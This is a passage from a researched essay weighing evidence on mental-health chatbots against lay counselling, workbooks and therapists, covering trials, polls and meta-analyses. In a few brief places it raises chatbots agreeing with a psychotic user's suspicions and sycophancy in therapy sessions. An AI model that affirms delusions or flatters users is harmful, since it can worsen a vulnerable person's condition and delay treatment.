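The researchers randomly assigned 24 clinics in Harare to offer either the bench or enhanced usual care, which consisted of a nurse's assessment, brief counselling, information about the patient's condition, and medication or a referral if needed. Of the 573 patients, 86% were women and about 42% had HIV. About 70% reported domestic violence or upheaval, so family was part of the problem for many of them.

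Six months later, 13.7% of patients from the Friendship Bench clinics scored 11 or more on the PHQ-9, the trial's cut-off for depression, compared with 49.9% of patients from the other clinics. That is about one fewer case of depression for every three people offered the bench. The interviewers didn't know which clinics had the bench, and 91% of patients completed the follow-up, so neither interviewer bias nor dropout can easily explain a gap this large. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where some of the researchers work, notes on its website that the trial included few men and followed patients for only six months.

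Supervisors supported the counsellors, and the team recorded every session to check that it covered the essentials. Counsellors phoned patients who missed a session and sometimes went to their homes if nobody answered. They repeated the symptom questionnaire after the third session and sent anyone who had become worse or was having suicidal thoughts to a psychiatrist. The researchers excluded people with current psychosis or suicidal intent and referred them to a hospital. People who had suicidal thoughts without intent could take part, and they benefited about as much as the other patients, according to *Lay-delivered talk therapies for adults affected by humanitarian crises*. A chatbot that teaches the same problem-solving steps would still lack most of these safeguards.

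Lay counsellors usually achieve less than this. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) cites studies in which lay people delivered five sessions of group therapy to women in Mexico and India. The sessions improved an index of mental health by 0.2 to 0.4 SD, which is a modest gain from a modest amount of help and about as much as the AI-based app that Angelucci and colleagues were testing. *Group Therapy and Mental Health* (Angelucci and Bennett, 2025), the registration of the Indian trial, describes a short course for low-income women in distress that isn't tied to any one diagnosis.

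The benefits of brief psychotherapy from non-specialists can last for years. *The Long-Run Effects of Psychotherapy on Depression, Beliefs, and Economic Outcomes* (Bhat, de Quidt and colleagues, 2023) followed up 775 adults from two Indian trials of such therapy four to five years later. Those who had been offered therapy were 11 percentage points less likely to be depressed than those who had not. The more effective of the two treatments prevented an average of nine months of depression over five years and cost $66 per person.

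*The effects of cash and group therapy in the context of conflict* (2026) reports a randomised trial in rural Ethiopia, where non-specialist health staff ran group therapy between 2022 and 2024, during active fighting. Sixteen months after the start, therapy alone had no lasting positive effect. The war may have undone any benefits, or the therapy may have had little effect to begin with. Either way, a health ministry can't assume that a course that worked in Harare or India will work everywhere.

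Money limits how far lay counselling can spread. A typical low-income country of ten million people spends $400,000 on mental health, which would pay for about 6,000 courses of treatment at $66 each. Lay counselling is an excellent alternative for governments and donors to create, but most people in distress can't find a lay counsellor.

### Ordinary professional care

People who do reach a professional often get less than the careful treatment that researchers test. In the Chilean study, almost half the patients whom doctors had diagnosed with depression recovered within six months, and few more recovered by the end of the year. One-third of undiagnosed patients recovered within six months, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the doctors' care may not explain the whole difference.

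*Improving access to psychological therapy* evaluated two pilot services in England in 2006 and 2007, one of which relied heavily on guided self-help and computerised CBT. Among people who attended at least two sessions, 55% to 56% recovered, though some would have recovered anyway. Only about 1,900 of the roughly 3,500 people who had finished with the services had attended that many. Angelucci and colleagues cite dropout rates as high as 50% for in-person psychotherapy.

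For a patient who has a referral, the alternative to a chatbot is a course of treatment that she may well leave early. A comparison that counts everyone who ever opened the chatbot should also count the patients who dropped out of therapy.

### Who uses language models for support, and why

KFF's poll has separate figures for mental health and health in general, which are easy to confuse. The first four rows show the share of each group who used AI for advice in the past year. The other rows show the share of AI health users who called each reason for using it a major one.

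| Group or reason | Share | Subject of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 16% | Mental health |
| Adults aged 18 to 29 | 28% | Mental health |
| Uninsured adults | 30% | Mental health |
| Insured adults | 14% | Mental health |
| Wanted quick information or support | 65% | Physical or mental health |
| Felt more comfortable looking things up privately | 36% | Physical or mental health |
| Couldn't afford to see a provider | 19% | Physical or mental health |
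| Had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment | 18% | Physical or mental health |

Uninsured people were twice as likely as insured people to ask AI about mental health. The two groups were equally likely to ask about physical health, which suggests that people turn to AI partly because they lack coverage for mental health care. Age may explain some of the gap, since young adults use AI more and are more likely to be uninsured.

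Most users still have insurance, because most Americans do. The poll's percentages are consistent with each other if about one adult in eight is uninsured. In that case, about a quarter of the people who ask AI about their mental health have no insurance. Insurance doesn't guarantee a therapist, but lack of it can't be the main explanation for most of this use.

The reasons users gave support the same conclusion, though they come from everyone who used AI for health, not only those who used it for mental health. Some people probably gave both cost and access as major reasons, so the share who gave at least one is between 19% and 37%. Among users under 30, 38% had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among those with household incomes below $40,000, 32% couldn't afford a provider. The scarcity argument seems to apply to a minority of users overall, and to a large minority of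 young and low-income users.

"Using AI for mental health" also covers several different activities. Eleven per cent of all adults looked up symptoms or conditions, about as many wanted advice or coping skills, and 9% talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion. A search engine is a good alternative for someone who wants to know what a panic attack is, but a poor one for someone who wants to talk about a divorce.

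Younger people show a similar mixture of unmet need and existing care. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those users, 63.3% had told nobody. The share using chatbots this way was 13.1% a year earlier, according to the research organisation RAND's announcement of the study, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). The announcement adds that 19.8% of the young people had received counselling from a mental health professional, about the same share as had used a chatbot for advice.

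Young people who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the odds of using chatbots compared with those who hadn't. If 17% of those who hadn't spoken to a physician used chatbots, for example, about 28% of those who had would use them. Distress probably drives both, since it gives young people more reason to see a doctor and to ask a chatbot. The finding counts against the idea that most young users have had no contact with the health system, though it doesn't show that those who spoke to a physician got good care, or any treatment at all.

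Greater need also seems to lead more adults to use AI for support. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had. Both figures cover only people who already use generative AI, so they will naturally be higher than KFF's 16% of all adults.

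Shame and cost are both barriers to therapy, but they may affect people's use of chatbots differently. In *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) analysed written survey comments from 395 users of Ash, a purpose-built chatbot. People who mentioned shame or stigma rated Ash 0.45 points more helpful on a five-point scale than those who didn't. The difference was 0.31 points for problems of access, such as waiting lists, and there was no clear difference for cost. But people who mentioned cost had 70% more sessions than those who didn't, while people who mentioned shame didn't use Ash any more than others did. Perhaps people who can't pay for therapy come back often because they have nowhere else to go, while people who feel ashamed value private conversations even if they have few.

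The study is weak evidence. Two of its four authors work for the company that makes Ash, and people who disliked the chatbot had probably stopped using it before the survey arrived. The researchers asked people who had never seen a professional why they hadn't, but asked former and current patients, about three-quarters of the sample, only for general thoughts about their experience. Some of those patients may have felt ashamed without mentioning it. The distinction is still worth keeping, because free therapy wouldn't help someone who is afraid to be seen in the waiting room.

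The help available also depends on the time of day, and even a woman with a therapist has few people to call in the middle of the night. In the trial by Angelucci and colleagues, 31% of the Mexican women had seen a therapist in the previous year, so many of them knew how to find one. Yet 37% of the women's sessions with the app began between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m.

### The standard applied to four people

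A woman with depression in a rural district with no clinic may still have a village health worker. *The Friendship Bench as a brief psychological intervention with peer support* (Fernando, Brown and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot in rural Zimbabwe in which village health workers visited depressed women at home every week for six weeks. Because it was a pilot, it's better evidence that such visits are practical than that they work. If she gets visits like these, a chatbot has to do better than a treatment that did very well in Harare, but if nobody visits her, even a fairly mediocre chatbot might be worth using. Either way, she needs a phone, a connection and a chatbot that writes well in her language, and in a low-income country she may well have no connection.

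An insured student who is too ashamed to see a therapist could get professional care next week but won't. His realistic alternative to a chatbot is probably to wait and hope, so a chatbot that helps a little would be an improvement. He should still ask himself whether he could bear one appointment, because a therapist might help him much more. His university should compare the chatbot with measures like the incentives and screening in India, which got more students with symptoms to make appointments. The best chatbot for him might be one that makes the appointment less frightening. A 60-year-old American told Siddals and colleagues that using a chatbot had made him more comfortable about talking to a therapist, but larger studies are needed to show whether this happens often.

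If a 15-year-old would talk to her school counsellor about her low mood, a chatbot that takes the counsellor's place should be compared with the counsellor, not with no help at all. At eleven at night, when the counsellor is unavailable, the chatbot only has to be better than lying awake until morning. The same conversation could be a sensible stopgap if she talks to the counsellor the next day, or a poor substitute if she decides she no longer needs to. Her parents and the counsellor may not find out which it was, since most young people who ask chatbots for this kind of advice keep it to themselves. Judged against her realistic alternatives, a chatbot that encouraged her to tell the counsellor would do much better than one that encouraged her to keep chatting.

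The standard is hardest to apply to a man in the early stages of psychosis who has begun to suspect that his neighbours are watching him. He doesn't think he is ill, so without a chatbot he might get no help for months. But a chatbot that agreed with his suspicions could leave him worse off than no help at all. The recovery rates for untreated depression don't apply to him, and neither does the Friendship Bench trial, which excluded people like him and sent them to a hospital. He may also have a sister who would notice that he has stopped sleeping and take him to a doctor. If he confides in the chatbot instead of her, she may notice later. For him, a chatbot meets the standard only if it avoids reinforcing the delusion and gets him to treatment at least as soon as his family would have.

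## Trials of chatbots against no treatment and against other help

A trial can test whether a chatbot improves on people's realistic alternatives only if the control group gets something close to those alternatives. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a count that found rigorous efficacy tests for only 16% of mental health chatbots that use language models.

### What each kind of control group can show

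Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, followed 305 users of Ash, the purpose-built chatbot, who began with at least moderate depression or anxiety. Their depression scores fell by 0.80 SD and their anxiety scores by 0.77 SD. These would be large benefits if Ash had caused the whole change, but the study had no control group, so the improvement is weak evidence that Ash helped.

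But people who join a study when they feel bad can evidently improve almost as much with hardly any treatment. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026), the control group received a digital CBT workbook, which they had open for an average of 16 minutes over six weeks. Their depression scores fell by 0.59 SD and their anxiety scores by 0.76 SD, though the two teams may have used slightly different formulas to calculate these changes. Hull and colleagues also left out anyone who never completed a second questionnaire, and people who disliked Ash were presumably less likely to complete one.

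A waitlist control accounts for improvement over time. People in the control group go on with their lives, so some talk to friends, a few find a therapist and many do nothing. Their average outcome therefore reflects the same kind of mix as the expected score of 11.2 for people like Ana without the chatbot. This makes a waitlist control nearly the right comparison for an organisation deciding whether to offer a chatbot.

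Comparison with a waiting list may still exaggerate the benefit. People who know that an app is coming may put off looking for other help, and some may feel disappointed and rate themselves a little lower, while people who already have the app expect to improve. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, argue that this problem is especially serious for language models, whose apparent empathy can raise expectations. They warn that a dull control can inflate the apparent benefit, while a control with helpful ingredients can hide a real one. Improvement that comes from hope is still worth having, provided that people feel better and don't just fill in the questionnaire differently.

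An active control is a harder test because both groups have something to use and some reason to hope for improvement. It also matches the choice Ana would face if she could borrow a workbook. But a tie is hard to interpret because both kinds of help may have worked, or neither may have. Researchers need a third group with no help to find out which.

Trials with active controls also need more participants, because two kinds of help usually differ less from each other than either does from no help. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of *d*. An effect of 0.5 therefore requires 64 people per group, and an effect of 0.2 requires 400. Many chatbot trials are much too small to detect the modest differences that would matter to someone choosing between two free products.

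### Six months with an app in Mexico

The Mexican trial by Angelucci and colleagues is large enough to detect modest effects and lasted longer than most. The researchers advertised on Facebook and Instagram in April and May 2025. More than 800,000 people saw the advertisements, about 31,000 clicked and 6,690 completed a screening survey. Women were eligible if they were between 18 and 50, lived in Mexico, had at least mild distress on a four-question screener, had no graduate education and had a household income below about $1,435 a month. The final 1,964 participants had signed a pledge to stay in the study.

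Half of the women got free access to the full version of Mindsurf, a commercial app based on CBT that combines an AI agent with a mood diary, self-assessments, and audio and guided exercises. The agent draws on a curated library of psychology texts, holds open conversations and directs users to suitable exercises. Angelucci and colleagues don't name the language model behind it. Women in the control group got the app after six months. Until then they could do whatever they would otherwise have done, and about 15% of them reported seeing a psychologist or therapist in the month before each survey. The control group therefore had a realistic mix of alternatives, as the best-available standard requires, rather than no help at all.

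The main outcome was an index that combined depression, anxiety, stress and well-being. Over the six months, women with access to the app scored 0.29 standard deviations (SD) better on it than the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of the women with access scored better than the control group's average. The benefit was about 0.30 SD after one and two months and 0.25 SD after six.

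The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about death and self-harm. Women offered the app scored about 1.6 points lower on average than the control group, which averaged 11.8. Half of the women offered the app still had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the control group. That is about one fewer case for every eight women offered the app, which is a useful benefit but far from a cure. For at least moderate anxiety, the rates were 34% among women offered the app and 43% in the control group. These comparisons include the 13% of women who never downloaded the app, so they estimate the effect of offering it, which is what a health ministry would need to know.

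An average can hide a minority who become much worse, so the researchers also compared rates of severe symptoms. Severe depression was 27% less common in the app group than in the control group, and severe anxiety was 14% less common. If the agent had badly harmed several women in every hundred, severe cases would probably have been more common in the app group, unless the app prevented even more of them. A trial of this size can't rule out rare harm. The benefit was largest for women who began with moderate distress, at 2.6 points on the PHQ-8, compared with 1.1 points for those with mild distress and 1.4 for those with severe distress.

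Of the women offered the app, 82% opened it at least once in the first week, but only 36% did in week 8 and 10% in week 26. Even women who kept full access for all six months used it for an average of only about four hours in total, yet most of the benefit remained at the end.

The researchers also tested whether longer use would have helped more. After three months, they randomly chose half of the app group to keep full access, while the other half kept only the mood diary. Women with longer access used the app 39% more in total, but their mental health was no better at six months. Their benefit over the control group was 0.23 SD, compared with 0.26 SD for women who had lost full access.

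Angelucci and colleagues think that the women learned useful habits early and kept them up. Women in the app group reported more breathing exercises, more writing about their feelings and steadier sleep routines, and they slept about ten minutes longer a night. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because people who feel better for any reason may also sleep better and look after themselves more. If the explanation is right, how long people keep using a chatbot is a poor measure of how well it works.

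Institutions that buy the app at scale pay about $1 per user per month, or $6 for the six-month trial. Women in the app group missed about two fewer days of work over that period, worth $35 at Mexico's minimum wage, which is enough to make the app look like good value. The researchers also calculate a total return of about 400 times the cost, but nearly all of that comes from valuing a year of healthy life at $100,000, which a Mexican health ministry might not accept.

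The researchers asked economists and mental health experts to forecast these results, and they predicted a benefit of 0.13 SD after three weeks and 0.12 SD after eight. The actual benefit was about 0.30 SD at both one and two months. The experts predicted fairly accurately how many women would still be using the app in week 8, so their mistake was mainly to underestimate how much it would help. A result this far from expert forecasts is valuable if it holds up, but the trial is worth repeating in another country.

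The trial may overstate the benefit, because the women reported their own symptoms and knew whether they had the app. A wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the result, since telling a random subset of the women the study's main hypothesis didn't increase the apparent benefit. Hope could still have influenced their answers. All the women had also responded to an online advertisement about emotional well-being, and more than 60% had some tertiary education. Women who would ignore such an advertisement may get less from an app.

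A bigger problem for the argument about language models is that the women got an agent, exercises, self-assessments and a diary together. The same exercises might have worked just as well without a language model. The researchers couldn't see the conversations, so they don't know whether the agent gave good advice. Women with the app also attended more psychotherapy than the control group, but this explains at most about 5% of the benefit.

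### Therabot and Flourish

Therabot is a better test of generated conversation, because conversation is most of what it offers. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depressive disorder, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned the participants to Therabot or a waiting list and sent the Therabot group daily prompts to use it. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), the chatbot reduced all three kinds of symptoms more than waiting did.

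Therabot users' symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, their anxiety by 31% and their concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These percentages include any improvement that would have come with time, so only the difference from the waiting-list group is evidence of Therabot's effect.

The trial matters because its participants had symptoms serious enough to call for treatment, and the chatbot wrote its own replies. But its 210 participants were split across three conditions and two groups, or about 35 people per condition in each group, so the size of the benefit for any one condition is uncertain. The developers also don't present Therabot as safe to run alone. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Jacobson says nothing replaces in-person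 care, but he adds that the United States averages 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. The researchers warn that generative AI can become dangerous for users in crisis if no clinician oversees it.

Other developers want to reach people before they become ill. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot uses several language models to suggest activities such as journaling, walking in nature or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to use the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. Students on the waiting list could still use existing campus support.

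By the sixth week, students with Flourish reported more positive emotion, with an effect size of 0.33. Their loneliness also fell faster and their sense of belonging grew. The researchers found no clear effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Students didn't need to have symptoms to join, so many had little room to improve, and six weeks is too short to tell whether fewer of them later become depressed. Most of the positive differences narrowly passed the usual statistical test. Two of the authors work for the company, and a third holds shares in it. Flourish may make student life slightly more pleasant, but the trial doesn't show that it prevents mental illness.

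### A chatbot against a workbook

McFadyen and colleagues ran a good test of Lederberg's suggestion that a machine might help much as a book does. They recruited 540 American adults who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and were not in therapy. They randomly assigned three-fifths of them to Limbic Care, an app that combines language models with other software to filter messages and select exercises. The researchers don't name the models. The rest got a digital workbook that used static text and pictures to teach the same CBT lessons and exercises in the same order. People in both groups chose a course on worry, low mood or sleep, and nobody earned extra money for using the app or workbook.

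People used the chatbot far more, but they didn't get better any faster:

| Average over six weeks | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes used | 61 | 16 |
| Fall in PHQ-9 (depression) | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Fall in GAD-7 (anxiety) | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |

By the rule of thumb, a trial of this size had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.25, so it probably didn't miss a large advantage for the chatbot. The researchers calculated that the results for depression and anxiety were each about six times as likely if the two kinds of help were equally good as if they differed. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Limbic Care, and the result went against their hypothesis, so bias is unlikely to explain it.

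The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show whether the two groups tied because both kinds of help did some good or because most of the improvement came with time. McFadyen and colleagues think both helped. They point out that symptoms fell by more than is typical on a waiting list, and that people who used either one for longer improved faster. But motivated people may both use the help for longer and recover faster, and it is hard to believe that 16 minutes with a workbook accounts for much of a 2.7-point fall.

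On either reading, the extra 45 minutes with the chatbot didn't produce a measurable benefit on average. Among chatbot users, anxiety fell more in those who did more of its "guided sessions", which explore a problem before choosing an exercise. The researchers treat this only as something to study further, because users chose whether to do the sessions.

If someone can get a decent workbook, the trial gives little reason to expect a CBT chatbot to reduce their symptoms more. They might still prefer the chatbot, since users rated Limbic Care as easier to use and more personal, and someone who dislikes workbooks may never open one. But many people in the control group barely opened their workbooks, and on average that group did as well as the chatbot group.

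### ChatGPT against a therapy chatbot

Most trials test products built for mental health, although a great many people talk to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of chatbot with no help. The 147 participants were adults from English-speaking countries who weren't receiving psychiatric treatment. The researchers asked one group to complete nine sessions over three weeks with ChatMind, a generative chatbot that uses solution-focused therapy, a brief method in which clients look for small practical steps towards a goal. They asked another group to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. ChatGPT ran mostly on GPT-4o and switched to the smaller GPT-4o-mini when people reached their message limit. The control group only filled in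 questionnaires and was told not to use a chatbot for psychological help.

Depression scores on the PHQ-9 were 0.47 SD lower with ChatMind than with no help, and 0.44 SD lower with ChatGPT. On a second depression questionnaire, the benefits were only 0.25 and 0.12 SD, which could easily be due to chance. Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety or well-being, though the differences favored the chatbots. The researchers had expected ChatMind, the therapy chatbot, to do better than ChatGPT, but it didn't clearly do so on any measure.

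That doesn't show that the two are equally good, because with 44 people in the ChatMind group and 60 in the ChatGPT group, the trial would usually miss a difference smaller than about half an SD. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. ChatMind might have done better if more people had completed it, but a treatment that many people don't finish is less useful in practice.

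The ChatGPT group's experience also differed from ordinary use, such as typing into ChatGPT for two hours on a bad night. The researchers asked participants to talk to it as if it were a therapy chatbot, for at least ten minutes three times a week, and sent them reminders.

A smaller trial suggests that a general model's instructions can matter. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) describes how researchers divided 60 Afghan women among a waiting list, standard GPT-4, and GPT-4 instructed to be empathetic, non-judgmental and sensitive to trauma. Anxiety and depression fell significantly more in the group using the instructed version than in the other two. With about 20 women per group, this result is only a hint, but it is useful because such instructions are easy to add.

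### Pooled results

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) is a meta-analysis that took a weighted average of the results of ten trials with 1,301 participants. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations. Their effect on anxiety was 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically zero.

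Eight of the ten trials tested scripted chatbots, so the headline figure mostly reflects an older technology. None tested Mindsurf, Therabot, Limbic Care or ChatGPT. Yuan and colleagues found similar effects on depression for scripted and generative chatbots, but two generative trials are too few to confirm this.

The average also combines very different results. A trial with 63 Chinese students found a benefit of 0.95 SD, while one with 487 adults in Malawi found 0.07 SD, which is compatible with no benefit. Malawi is the only low-income country in the analysis, so its result bears most directly on severe shortages of care, and it is also the least encouraging. The chatbot there was scripted, and a better one might have helped more. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new, similar setting could plausibly range from a large benefit to a small harm, and they rate the certainty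 of the evidence as low.

Chatbots did better against books (0.53 SD) than against waiting lists (0.19 SD), the opposite of what we would expect if waiting lists exaggerate benefits. The difference may come from who took part, since four of the five trials against books recruited young people, mostly college students, while the large Malawi trial lowers the waitlist figure. A book can also be a weak comparison unless it teaches the same exercises as the chatbot, as the workbook in the Limbic trial did.

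Therapists treat many anxiety disorders with exposure, in which people gradually face what they fear. Yuan and colleagues point out that only one of the ten chatbots used it. The Mexican trial did find a benefit for anxiety of about 0.20 SD, so chatbots may still help with it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 trials of chatbots that generate at least some of their replies, including Therabot and Limbic Care. The average benefit was 0.30 standard deviations (SD) across all outcomes and 0.49 SD for depression. The effect on anxiety was uncertain. Several of the trials had little to do with therapy, so the analysis may be less relevant than it looks. In some, students practised spoken English with a chatbot and reported how anxious they felt. In others, patients used ChatGPT to learn about anaesthesia or a knee operation.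 Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 14 trials to be at low risk of bias, and they found signs that trials with positive results were more likely to be published.

### Which people and which chatbots the results cover

These are the main trials of chatbots that generate their replies:

| Trial | Chatbot and model | People and length | Comparison | Result for depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
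| Angelucci and colleagues | Mindsurf, model not named | 1,964 distressed women, six months | Waiting list | About 0.3 SD better |
| Heinz and colleagues | Therabot, fine-tuned models | 210 adults with clinical-level symptoms, eight weeks | Waiting list | Better |
| Cachia and colleagues | Flourish, several models | 486 students, six weeks | Waiting list | No clear difference |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Limbic Care, models not named | 540 adults with symptoms, six weeks | CBT workbook | No clear difference |
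| Kuta and colleagues | ChatMind, model not named | 147 adults in all, three weeks | No help; ChatGPT | 0.47 SD better than no help on one of two measures; no clear difference from ChatGPT |
| Kuta and colleagues | ChatGPT, mostly GPT-4o | Same trial | No help | 0.44 SD better on one of two measures |
| *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* | GPT-4 with supportive instructions | 60 Afghan women | Standard GPT-4; waiting list | Better than both |

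The evidence is best for adults with mild or moderate depression. Women with severe distress also benefited in Mexico, but scoring high on a short questionnaire is very different from having psychosis, mania or a suicidal crisis. Researchers often, and understandably, excluded people in those situations. McFadyen and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a risk of self-harm, and Hull and colleagues excluded people with psychotic disorders or active suicidal thoughts. A good average result for depressed adults is therefore no reason to expect that a chatbot will help someone with paranoid suspicions about his neighbours.

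Most of the trials lasted three to eight weeks, which covers much of a 67-day wait for a psychiatrist but very little of the eleven years that can pass between first symptoms and first treatment. A 2024 review cited in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety at a three-month follow-up. The Mexican trial suggests otherwise and is larger and longer than most, but it is a single trial of one app. Its control group got the app after six months, so the trial can't show whether the benefit lasts a year.

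In trials, purpose-built chatbots have worked better than a waiting list, at least for depression and over a couple of months. Trials haven't shown that they reduce symptoms more than a workbook with the same content. This evidence is enough to support the third premise of the scarcity argument for people who would otherwise do little or nothing, but not for people who would otherwise use a good workbook.

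There is much less evidence that general-purpose chatbots help, even though far more people use them. The main support comes from a study in which Kuta and colleagues asked 60 people to talk to ChatGPT for three weeks. Among the Afghan women, standard GPT-4 did worse than the instructed version. Both models are several generations old. Newer ones may well be better, but they need their own trials, in which people use them as they normally would.

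## How language models compare with trained therapists

Researchers have compared language models with therapists on how they answer single questions in writing, how they conduct whole sessions and, much less often, whether their patients get better. A model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

### Written answers to single questions

Models look best at answering written questions, the task that least resembles therapy. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* used 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public message board where licensed therapists had answered questions about depression, relationships and other troubles. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama answered the same questions without special instructions. Then 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated the answers without being told that AI had written some of them. Both groups found the models' answers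 clearer, more respectful and more supportive than the therapists'.

Yet 74% of participants said they would prefer a human therapist if they needed support. The therapists were also reluctant to recommend models for anything beyond general information, often because they worried about incorrect or harmful content. Someone can admire a written response and still want help from a person who will remember them the following week.

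The ratings also overstate the models' performance a little. Therapists replying to a stranger on a message board have little reason to write at length, and the models' answers were longer, which may have made them seem more supportive. The researchers checked every answer beforehand to make sure none contained harmful content, so the ratings don't measure how often a model gives a harmful answer.

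### Conversations and whole sessions

A therapist often can't say anything very useful in reply to a first message, because she doesn't yet know enough. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave 17 licensed therapists and a set of popular chatbots the same two scripted conversations, each with five or six messages from a fictional client. One client had a relationship problem that involved both partners' parents. The other described depression and social anxiety, and later suicidal thoughts. The researchers then counted what each side did:

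| Average number of times | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Taught something about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmed something the client said or did | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured the client | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The chatbots also wrote more than three times as many words as the therapists. If Ana writes that she has stopped seeing her friends, a therapist might ask what happened the last time she saw them. A chatbot might instead list five ways to reconnect, none of which would help if her friends had sided with her ex-husband.

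The client's messages followed a script regardless of what the therapist or chatbot wrote, so the therapists' questions went unanswered and the study can't show whether asking them would have helped. The chatbots date from May 2024, and a developer can instruct a newer model to ask more questions and give less advice. Scholich and colleagues conclude that general-purpose chatbots are unsuitable for mental health conversations. Two scripts are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, though there are other reasons for caution in a crisis.

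Researchers usually judge a whole session with the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors also use to assess human therapists. A rater reads or watches the session and scores general skills, such as warmth, and skills specific to CBT, such as setting an agenda and helping the client question a belief. The maximum score is 66, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence.

An early comparison favoured the psychiatrist over the model. According to Psychiatric News (2025), a psychiatrist experienced in CBT and ChatGPT-3.5 each held a 45-minute typed session with the same person playing a patient. Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees read the transcripts without knowing that AI was involved, and 43% rated the psychiatrist as very skilful, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. However, the comparison involved only one psychiatrist and one simulated patient, and the model was already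 old when the results appeared.

In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues had 65 students with mild to moderate distress each use a CBT chatbot for half an hour. A second model monitored the conversation and determined when the chatbot should move to the next stage of the session. The researchers compared the chatbot's scores with those of human therapists in 18 earlier studies. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the adjusted average was 38.1 for the chatbot and 40.3 for the human therapists, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations.

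The therapists' lead is less reliable than it looks, because it must come from the weaker studies. In the six therapist studies with the best methods, they scored about the same as the chatbot, and in the five of medium quality they scored lower. The therapists' average was also barely above the threshold for competence, which suggests that many of their sessions fell below it.

The chatbot's inconsistency is more worrying than its average, because it scored at least 40 in only 30 of its 65 sessions. It was better than the human therapists at expressing empathy and working collaboratively, but worse at finding the beliefs behind a problem and fitting the technique to the person. The raters were graduate students who knew they were reading a chatbot's work, and they had only the text, although the scale was designed for recordings. Herbener told Dolan that the scale may need to change to account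 for sycophancy, since a therapist often has to challenge a client's beliefs.

The best result for AI comes from Limbic, the company that makes the Limbic Care app. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) tested Limbic's software, which checks each message for signs of emotion and risk, revises the language model's draft reply and steers the session through the stages of CBT. In the trial, 227 people had a live session with an ordinary model, a model with this software, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts without knowing who or what had produced them. Models with the software scored higher than the therapists, and 43% higher than the same models without it.

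Blind raters and live sessions make this a better test than most. However, as Emora Health's *AI outperformed therapists* points out, there were only six human therapists, and they had to type. Typing deprives therapists of the tone of voice and facial expressions they normally rely on, but doesn't disadvantage a language model. The scale also rewards structure, which the software always provides.

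A language model that fairly outscores therapists on this scale might still not help patients much. When McFadyen and colleagues tested Limbic Care against a digital workbook, depression and anxiety fell about as much with the workbook as with the app. The two studies may have used different versions of the software, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a high score for technique means patients will recover. Rollwage and colleagues do report that 52% of the app's users with the most exposure to the software recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. But the software is most active in structured sessions, so the first group probably includes more people who were willing to work through them, and some users were also seeing a human therapist.

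### Patients' outcomes

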